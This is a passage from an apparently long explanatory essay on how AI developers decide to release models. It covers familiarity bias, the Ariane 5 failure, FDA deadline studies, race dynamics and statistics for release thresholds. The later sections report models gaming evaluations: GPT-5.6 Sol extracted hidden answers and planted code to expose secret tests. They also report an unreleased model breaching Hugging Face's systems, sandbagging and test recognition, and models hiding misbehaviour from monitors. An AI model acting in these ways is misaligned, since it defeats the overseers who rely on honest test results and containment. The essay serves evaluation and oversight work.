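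McCammon's main comparison used exposure scores instead of counts, but the missing trips can distort those too. Suppose skiers make 10,000 trips to each kind of slope, half on days with few warning signs and half on days with many. On unfamiliar slopes, they have 5 accidents on days with few signs and 15 on days with many. On familiar slopes, local knowledge cuts these to 1 and 9. Days with many signs account for 90% of the accidents on familiar slopes, but 75% on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who saw only the accidents might conclude that familiarity makes skiers reckless, even though skiers on familiar slopes went out in the same conditions and had half as many accidents as those on unfamiliar ones. McCammon acknowledged that local knowledge might have contributed to his result. He thought skiers had greatly overestimated how much safer familiar slopes were, but accident records alone can't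 establish that.

Johnson and colleagues also object that the categories are vague. It is unclear how many visits make a slope familiar, or whether it counts if only one member of the party has been there. A skier may also know a mountain's terrain well without knowing the condition of this week's snow. Similarly, a release team can know a model's design well but not how the latest round of training changed it.

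Johnson and colleagues describe two experiments that give better evidence of cause and effect. One asked 266 people on introductory avalanche courses in the United States how likely they would be to ski a series of imagined slopes, and the other asked 376 people in northern Italy similar questions online. The researchers varied the descriptions systematically, so that the familiar slopes did not also tend to have safer snow or better skiers. In both studies people were more willing to ski a slope they were told they knew. But the official avalanche forecast affected their answers most, and people may not do what they say they would. Familiarity probably makes people more willing to go ahead, though how many accidents it causes is unknown. McCammon doubted that lessons in psychology would change this and wanted simple decision rules that people could apply on the slope.

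### Ariane 5

Engineers may misjudge even a component they know very well, because what they know holds only under certain conditions. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, was almost the same as Ariane 4's, especially in its software, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

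One part of that software aligned the system before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because earlier Ariane rockets had needed this to restart a countdown quickly if it stopped in the last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The board presumed that they had not wanted to change something that worked well on Ariane 4.

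The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5's horizontal speed early in flight was much higher than Ariane 4's, so the number became too large. The system's computer responded to the error by shutting down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main flight computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions. The rocket veered off course and broke apart.

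The project's engineers had considered this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause it. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed each value was physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's requirements.

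Engineers tested the equipment rigorously, and in some respects more harshly than Ariane 5 required. But nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path, and simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. Its first recommendations, listed in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, were to switch off the alignment function after lift-off and to run complete simulations with as much real equipment and as realistic data as possible.

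The board also wanted engineers to assume that software was faulty until the best available methods had shown that it worked, instead of assuming it was correct until someone found a fault. It added that every critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits, which would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's flight path. AI developers could similarly record with each test result which tools the model had, how long it could work and which safeguards were on. Reviewers could then see whether the planned release went beyond those conditions. Their job would be harder than that of the rocket's engineers, who could calculate the new flight path in advance, because nobody can yet list every way further training might change a model.

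### When a model counts as new

In AI, people rely on familiarity when they treat a new model as the old one with a few improvements. Sometimes they are right. A developer that corrects a display fault shouldn't have to repeat months of testing for biological weapons risks, and a rule requiring that would delay urgent security fixes. Developers therefore need a way to decide when a model is different enough to warrant full testing.

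A developer can look at what went into the model, such as additional computing power or a new training method. This is easy to check before testing starts, but a small amount of training can sometimes change behaviour a great deal. Alternatively, the developer can run a short set of tests, then run the full set if scores rise by more than a fixed amount. This works only for dangers that the short set covers. A developer can also require a new review whenever a model gets more users or more access, even if the model hasn't changed.

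OpenAI requires reviews of this last kind. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards before letting the model advance. This guards against part of the Ariane mistake, since the conditions of use change when a model moves from employees to the public, even if the model does not.

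OpenAI also has rules based on what a model can do. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a covered system that reaches "High" capability, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting this policy in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Much of the policy dated from 2023. A capability level doesn't depend on how similar two models seem, but somebody still has to measure the new model. A developer that assumes the level is unchanged because the update is small is still relying on familiarity.

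Any rule about the size of a change also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose a developer runs full tests only when a model is at least 25% more capable than the previous one, on some agreed measure, and each release improves by 8%. No release triggers the tests, yet after ten releases the model is about 2.2 times as capable as the original (1.08¹⁰). If the developer instead compares each model with the last fully tested model, the third release triggers the tests because it is about 26% more capable (1.08³ ≈ 1.26).

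Even one small improvement can matter a lot when a task has many steps. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). At 98% per step, it will succeed in about 67%. A reviewer who saw the three-point gain could reasonably call the model a minor update, even though it would finish the whole task almost twice as often.

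OpenAI treated the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as too small a change to announce. But it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the version number suggests a small step from GPT-6 Astra.

Familiar safeguards need the same scrutiny. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model from reaching outside systems, may contain one model reliably and fail with a more capable one. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now tests its research systems by having its strongest models try to break out of them.

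### "No more capable than a model already released"

Developers can also defend a release by arguing that people can already get an equally capable model. If a criminal could do the same damage with the older model, holding back the new one would not prevent that damage, so *p* in the expected-cost rule is close to zero for that kind of harm. OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track include a related test, that the risk must be "net new".

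This is a good argument when the same people can get the older model on similar terms and the two models are equally capable. But equal test scores are weaker evidence of equal capability than they seem. If each model solves 50 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence range for the difference between them is about 14 percentage points either way, assuming independent results. The new model could therefore be considerably better at dangerous work without the test showing it. Narrowing the range to 3 points either way would take about 2,100 tasks per model.

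Two equally capable models can also behave differently. One may be more likely to flatter users or to get around a restriction to finish its task. Their safeguards may differ too. If the old model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the new one refuses 95%, the new one will answer five times as many of them, even if its answers are no better. And if the developer kept the old model on its own servers but publishes the new one's weights, users can remove safeguards they previously had to work around.

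The comparison also assumes that releasing the older model was acceptable, but that release may have been a mistake whose harm nobody has noticed yet. A company that is alone in offering a dangerous capability can still withdraw it or restrict access. Once a second company has matched it, neither can remove the capability from the market on its own, and each can cite the other's model as a reason to keep its own available.

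## What schedule pressure changes

A launch date can change a release decision even though it has no bearing on whether the model is safe. It limits how much evidence people gather and pushes them towards judging by overall feeling. It can also mean that anyone who wants to wait has to prove that the model is dangerous. The best evidence from real decisions comes from drug regulators, who work to deadlines and whose mistakes often show up later in public records.

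### Less time to look

Some dangers take a long time to find. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, found some concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

Suppose a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day they haven't found it yet. If finding it takes them *τ* days on average, the chance that they find it within *t* days is

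1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*).

Suppose also that, before testing, the team puts the chance that such an ability exists at *q*. If *t* days of testing find nothing, that chance should fall to

*q* e^(−*t*/*τ*) ÷ (1 − *q* + *q* e^(−*t*/*τ*)).

The table uses *τ* = 60 days and *q* = 10%.

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the ability if it exists | Chance that it exists if testers found nothing |
|---|---|---|
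| 7 | 11% | 9.0% |
| 30 | 39% | 6.3% |
| 60 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 180 | 95% | 0.55% |

A week of testing that finds no dangerous ability should barely change anyone's view of whether the model has one. But "no dangerous ability found" is an accurate summary whether testing lasted a week or six months, so a busy reviewer could easily treat the two results alike.

More testing time isn't always worthwhile. In this example, the first 60 days bring the chance of detection to 63%, while the next 120 add only 32 percentage points. Faster testing can also replace longer testing. If automation made the search ten times as fast, a week would give a 69% chance of finding the ability. That would work only for kinds of attack people already know how to automate, and someone would still have to read the results.

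Some evidence suggests that deadlines make drug reviewers consult less. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies and tied the money to review deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Drugs approved just before a deadline may have been even less likely to, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models. FDA staff also told government inspectors in 2003 that they had too little time to debate applications and that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review.

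The labels matter because the FDA approves a drug for specific uses at specific doses, with warnings. A rushed reviewer can be right to approve a drug and still get the dose wrong. Similarly, a rushed AI developer may be right to release a model but give too little thought to who should have access or which tools the model can use.

### More weight on the overall feeling

People who like a technology tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. The two judgements should be more independent. For example, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is both more useful to defenders and more dangerous in the hands of criminals.

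Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies. Higher benefit ratings tended to go with lower risk ratings, and this relationship was stronger when people had to answer under time pressure. The researchers propose that people with little time rely more on whether they feel good or bad about the thing as a whole, and base both ratings on that feeling.

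Hurried people who dislike a model may see more risk in it. But a team that has spent a year building a model and is about to launch it probably likes it, so in a release meeting its members will usually lean towards going ahead. The participants rated general hazards without test results in front of them. Good test results might weaken the effect, although a tight schedule tends to leave reviewers with less data.

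### Who has to prove what

In a careful review, the people who want to release a system have to show that it is safe enough. Under schedule pressure, this burden can shift to the people who want to wait, who then have to show that it is unsafe. This happened to the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch the night before the shuttle flew. Overwhelming evidence leads to the same decision under either standard, but thin evidence can lead to a release under the second that the first would have prevented.

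Suppose a developer will accept a model that fails on up to 1% of test prompts. Under one rule, it releases the model only if tests show with the usual 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Under the other, it releases the model unless tests show with the same confidence that the rate is above 1%. The table gives the chance of release under each rule for a bad model that fails 3% of the time and a good one that fails 0.1%.

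| Rule | Number of tests | Bad model released | Good model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only if shown to be safe | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Release only if shown to be safe | 500 | Almost 0% | 91% |
| Release unless shown to be unsafe | 50 | 81% | Almost 100% |
| Release unless shown to be unsafe | 500 | 7% | Almost 100% |

With 50 tests, even a perfect score can't show that the failure rate is below 1%, so the stricter rule blocks every model. The looser rule blocks a model only after three failures, and the bad model will usually produce fewer. With 500 tests, both rules usually get both models right.

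The rules also create opposite incentives. A team that must show safety before it can launch has a reason to test more, while a team whose critics must show danger can launch more easily if it tests less. The looser rule avoids needless holds, and a developer might reasonably choose it for a harm that is minor and easy to undo. The danger is that a team may switch from one rule to the other as the launch date approaches, without anyone deciding that it should.

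*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) argues that drug regulators have their own reasons to lean towards approval when they are rushed. The FDA approves about 60% of applications, so approval is already the normal outcome. Politicians and journalists count approvals. A rejection brings immediate protests from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm it prevents is invisible, as it is when an AI developer holds back a model. Carpenter and colleagues make a similar point about missed deadlines. These explanations are plausible, but neither group tested them directly. Cohen and colleagues had no dates for rejections, so they could not check whether rejections also rise before a deadline.

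### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The FDA had six months to review drugs with priority status and twelve months to review others, until Congress cut the twelve months to ten in 1997. The agency had to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

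Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether drugs approved shortly before a deadline caused more problems later. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most prominent warning. They first reported such problems with 14% of the deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted that they had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's records had also missed some. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

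The difference was still threefold after the correction, but it rests on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings are a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from roughly 2 to 18 points.

The 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and showed that the deadlines had changed when the FDA acted. Before there were deadlines, approval was less likely in the sixth month of review than in the fourth. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Two months after the deadline, this likelihood had dropped nearly twelvefold, presumably because a late approval no longer counted towards the agency's target.

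They then compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For a drug approved in the last two months before its deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These estimates are very uncertain, as the standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Safety alerts were also significantly more common for these drugs, but discontinued doses were not.

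Haste may not be why drugs approved just before a deadline cause more harm. A drug with worrying or ambiguous trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be approved close to the deadline, and it might cause more harm however carefully the agency reviewed it. The results held when Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, priority status and the number of drugs already treating the same condition, and when they compared matched groups of similar drugs. A comparison with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed also supported their conclusion. In addition, the hardest cases should overrun the deadline altogether, which would put them in the comparison group and make the deadline drugs look better. Still, reviewers can have doubts about a drug that none of these measures capture, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that they can't rule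 out such differences.

Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported in 2008 that the FDA could not reproduce the study's original numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before their deadline. In the study's revised data only 28% were, so the two sides seem to have disagreed even about which drugs counted as approved close to the deadline. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. In their cleaned data, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

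Neither side is neutral, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA and Carpenter was defending his own result. Approvals seem to bunch before deadlines, as Throckmorton's own remark suggests. It is much less certain that the bunched drugs are more dangerous, and the sevenfold figure for withdrawals is too imprecise to rely on.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Cohen and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying dates that were not official deadlines. They collected 3,312 approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also rose by almost half in the last ten days or so of each month. No regulator had a December quota that could explain this, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

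The pattern followed local holidays too. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but approvals elsewhere did not. Approvals rose before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in Europe or the United States. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved for the same diseases at other times, and month-end approvals in the United States showed a similar gap. The December result was clear in the European data but only marginally significant in the American data with all the controls included. In the United States, reported adverse effects per December drug were about 10% higher when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, as one would expect if regulators reviewed each drug more quickly when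 they had more to approve.

Hard cases are a less convincing explanation here. December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and had not spent longer under review. To check whether companies had timed their riskiest applications to reach a distracted regulator in December, the researchers used application dates to work out when each drug's decision was due. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others. The increase appeared only among drugs that regulators actually approved in December.

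Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure of safety, though. Doctors, patients and manufacturers file them when they suspect a drug caused harm, and a popular drug attracts more of them because more people take it. Adjusting for use in the United States did not remove the effect. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports per drug, taking 20% of the result as excess, and counting 7.6% of that excess as deaths. It therefore assumes that haste caused the whole 20% gap and that the drugs caused the reported deaths.

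They also could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a quicker review might do more good than harm, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year rather than in the week before a holiday. One remedy they propose is a "holding tank", in which a drug approved during a rush gets one more review before it goes on sale. An AI developer could likewise approve a model on the planned date but require a short second review, with no launch event attached, before anyone gets access.

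### How long AI developers test

Most public evidence on AI testing time comes from insiders who spoke to journalists. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

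In a broader account from April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for o3, a new model designed to reason at length before answering. Some had less than a week. One tester called the change "reckless" and said OpenAI should be growing more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

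OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety and pointed to its automated tools and its testing of near-final versions. Automation could make up for much of the lost time, as the earlier example shows, but only if it speeds up both existing tests and the search for new dangers. Testing a near-final version is reasonable when the remaining changes are small and someone checks that they are.

The comparison between six months and a few days may also exaggerate the change. Six months was the testing period for a whole model, whereas a few days may have been the time one group had within a longer process. All these articles draw on the same report, so their agreement is very little extra evidence.

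METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple agent setups, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. An agent setup is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected more testing time to give a more thorough result. A score from such limited testing is best read as a minimum, because a user with a better setup and several months to spare might get o3 to succeed at a task it failed in METR's tests.

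Nobody has compared the later safety records of AI models that had long and short reviews, as Carpenter and Cohen did for drugs. The sample would be tiny. Developers also presumably give the most testing to the models they worry about most, so a simple comparison could make long reviews look harmful.

### Why a rival's date is harder to move

FDA decisions cluster before deadlines even though the agency has no competitor. Competition gives AI developers more reason to hurry. According to The Decoder, sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

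A developer can change a release date that is only an internal plan and estimate the loss from a delay, but when the date depends on a rival, that loss depends partly on what the rival does. Suppose a six-week delay means a loss of 2 for the developer if its rival also waits, but 10 if the rival launches and takes its customers, while launching now, with the tests unfinished, carries an expected loss of 5 to the developer itself. If the rival waits, the developer should wait too, because 2 is less than 5. If the rival launches, the developer loses less by launching as well, because 5 is less than 10.

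The developer usually has to choose without knowing. If it puts the probability that the rival will wait at *r*, waiting has an expected cost of

2*r* + 10(1 − *r*) = 10 − 8*r*,

which is below 5 only when *r* is above 62.5%. Two developers could both prefer a world in which both wait, and both launch anyway because neither is confident enough in the other. Neither has to be reckless or to misjudge its own model.

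The pressure to launch gets worse if launching first brings a large gain. If a developer can gain 4 by launching while its rival waits, the net loss from launching falls from 5 to 1. That is less than the loss from waiting, so the developer does better to launch whatever it expects the rival to do. In that case, trust would not be enough to produce a delay, and the developers would need a rule that applied to both of them. City AM noted in 2025 that neither the United States nor Britain had binding regulation of this kind.

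Competition doesn't determine every release date. A developer with a comfortable lead, or with customers who care about reliability, may lose little by waiting, and OpenAI did slow the release of GPT-6 Astra. Executives can also use a rival as an excuse for a date they wanted anyway. One way to tell is to ask whether the launch date would change if the rival announced a two-month delay. If it wouldn't, the rival was not the reason for the date.

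## How a go or no-go threshold works

A go or no-go threshold is meant to keep schedule pressure from changing the standard of proof. AI developers usually write thresholds as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers' policies typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

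### The seven parts

Suppose a developer worries that its next model will let unskilled criminals break into company networks. A complete rule for deciding whether to release the model has seven parts, each of which can prevent a particular shortcut.

| Part | In this example | Shortcut it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to be avoided | Unskilled criminals break into company networks | Judging the model by an overall good or bad feeling |
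| Indicator | How many of 100 hacking tasks the model completes without help | Assuming the model is safe because it seems familiar |
| Cut-off | 50 passes | Moving the standard of proof as the launch date approaches |
| Safety margin | None yet, since the developer also believes a 50% pass rate is dangerous | Treating a narrow escape as a success |
| Action | The model stays inside the company until new safeguards pass a test | Carrying on because so much work has gone into the launch |
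| Person who must act | The head of security, who doesn't report to the launch team | Going along with the group or a respected leader |
| Procedure for exceptions | A written waiver from the board, with reasons and an expiry date | Letting one harmless exception become normal practice |

The rule as a whole also blocks the argument from recent success, since nothing in it refers to how the last launch went.

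A threshold stated in words is easier to dispute than a numerical one. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Someone else could read the same evidence and disagree about whether the acceleration counts as dramatic. Disputes over a numerical threshold are mostly about whether the test was any good.

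The action also needs to be specific. If 50 passes lead only to "further review", the team still has to hold the meeting that the threshold was supposed to replace. Without a written procedure for exceptions, people will probably make them anyway when a hold seems absurd, and leave no record.

Somebody still has to choose the number 50, and can use the same shortcuts to do so. Choosing early makes it harder to pick a convenient number, but only somewhat, because a developer often has a fair idea of what its next model will score. The launch plan may therefore strongly influence even a cut-off chosen when the model is half trained.

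### Margins and retests

A test score varies by chance even when a model's ability doesn't. If a model passes each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it scores below 50 out of 100 is

Σ C(100, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 49,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks it passes. For a model with a true pass rate of 55%, this comes to about 13%. The model is over the line that the developer believes to be dangerous, but about one time in eight it will get a score that allows its release.

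Suppose the launch team may retest twice and keep the score most favourable to release. The model then needs a lucky result on only one of the three tests, which has a probability of 1 − 0.865³, or about 35%. This is true even though nobody has cheated or changed the cut-off, and each retest may have seemed reasonable at the time.

The table compares this model with one whose true pass rate is 45%, which the developer would hold needlessly if it triggered the rule.

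| Rule | 55% model released | 45% model held |
|---|---|---|
| One test, hold from 50 passes | 13% | 18% |
| Three tests, keep the lowest score, hold from 50 | 35% | 0.6% |
| Three tests, add the scores, hold from 150 of 300 | 4% | 5% |
| One test, hold from 40 passes | 0.1% | 87% |

Retesting does harm here only because the team throws away the unfavourable scores. If it counts all three, it makes fewer errors of both kinds than it would with one test. A developer can therefore allow retests, for instance when a computer crashes during the first test, as long as it decides beforehand what justifies a retest and keeps every valid result. These figures assume that each test uses new tasks. If the team repeats the same 100 tasks and the model tends to give the same answers, the scores will vary less and picking the best one will make less difference.

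Holding a model at 40 or more passes, instead of 50 or more, adds a safety margin of 10. This nearly eliminates mistaken releases of the 55% model, but it also holds the 45% model most of the time. For every hundred models of each kind, the margin prevents about 13 mistaken releases and causes about 68 needless holds. If the two kinds are equally common, the expected-cost rule favors the margin when a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as a needless hold. For severe harms, the ratio could easily be much higher than five.

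If chance were the only problem, adding tasks would often work better than adding a margin. With 400 tasks and a rule to hold any model that passes 200 or more, the developer would release the 55% model about 2% of the time and hold the 45% model less than 3% of the time. But adding tasks doesn't help when the test underestimates what the model can do. Suppose the testers' methods draw out only four-fifths of what a determined criminal could get from the model, so that the 55% model passes only 44% of tasks. On a 100-task test, the developer would then hold the model about 13% of the time with a threshold of 50 passes, and about 82% of the time with a threshold of 40.

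Some developers already use a version of this. Google DeepMind's policy includes early-warning tests with "alert thresholds". Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. These developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. In effect, they treated an uncertain result as a crossing, which is a sensible default when the harm is severe and the safeguards are much less burdensome than a full hold.

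### How indicators fail

An indicator can fail because the test is too easy. A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it, so it can no longer tell strong models apart. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

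A threshold based on breaking into Zero Energy would have given no early warning, because models went from never succeeding to succeeding every time. The success rate also can't rank the two models that passed, because GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. The two models did differ in speed. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A developer could measure time or cost instead when pass rates stop being useful, but it would have to set the new cut-off before the next model's results arrived.

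Zero Energy also shows that a single test can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A misconfigured router made the test easier by letting the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. But AISI thought that better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could each improve the models' results.

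Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral software. It scored 99.9% with software that handled its context differently, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. These puzzles don't test dangerous ability, but if they did, a cut-off of 80% would have allowed the model's release under the first setup and blocked it under the second. A threshold therefore has to specify the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. For misuse, the right setup is probably the best one a plausible criminal could assemble, though a developer that hopes for a low score has little incentive to build it.

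Developers can also fit a model to the test. Suppose a model would pass 55 of the 100 hacking tasks, and the developer trains it until it fails 20 of those 55. It now scores 35, below even the stricter trigger, but it may still pass 55% of similar tasks that the developer never used. This can happen unintentionally, because a team that fixes whatever its tests reveal will gradually fit the model to those tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, whose training used thumbs-up ratings, had a similar problem. One safeguard is to have outsiders keep a second set of tasks secret and to compare the model's scores on both sets. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned the developer's test.

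Even without such training, a test can miss a change that matters. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

A model may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues say this has become more common, and that researchers have observed models "sandbagging", or underperforming during an evaluation, in experiments. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and suspects that future versions will always recognise tests. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it, and OpenAI's finding is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra did.

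A margin would still give little protection against sandbagging. If the 55% model deliberately failed four in ten of the tasks it could do, it would pass only 33%, and a rule that holds release at 40 or more passes would catch it about 8% of the time. Tests of behaviour are even more vulnerable, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get a perfect score.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

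In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different values for the same indicator, the model's "time horizon" (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

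GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests METR would use to grade its work. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

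| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a developer had set a cut-off at 40 hours, a normal working week, the release decision would have depended on the scoring method. The model would have been below the cut-off under METR's usual method and above it under either alternative.

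Each method has a reasonable argument behind it. Counting a stolen answer as a success overstates the model's ability, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. But counting every stolen answer as a failure may understate what the model could do without cheating. Excluding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. For a threshold about hacking, some of the cheating would itself be evidence of the dangerous ability.

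METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It therefore concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely on these comparisons because the indicator had failed. A threshold should state in advance how to score cheating and what to do if the test gives no usable answer.

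METR also found some comfort in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company and OpenAI had told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide it. For the same reason, a cut-off on the number of observed incidents couldn't distinguish a model that behaved well from one that hid its misbehaviour.

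OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this approval process did not lead it to change any conclusions, but also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For a threshold to work, the developer would ideally have no power to block the result.

METR's time horizons may also overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that they greatly overstate performance in real work, because automatic marking favours tasks with clear answers. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on real tasks. If he is right, a release threshold based on these tests would hold back models needlessly. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful,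 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to mark them, which is slower and more open to dispute.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

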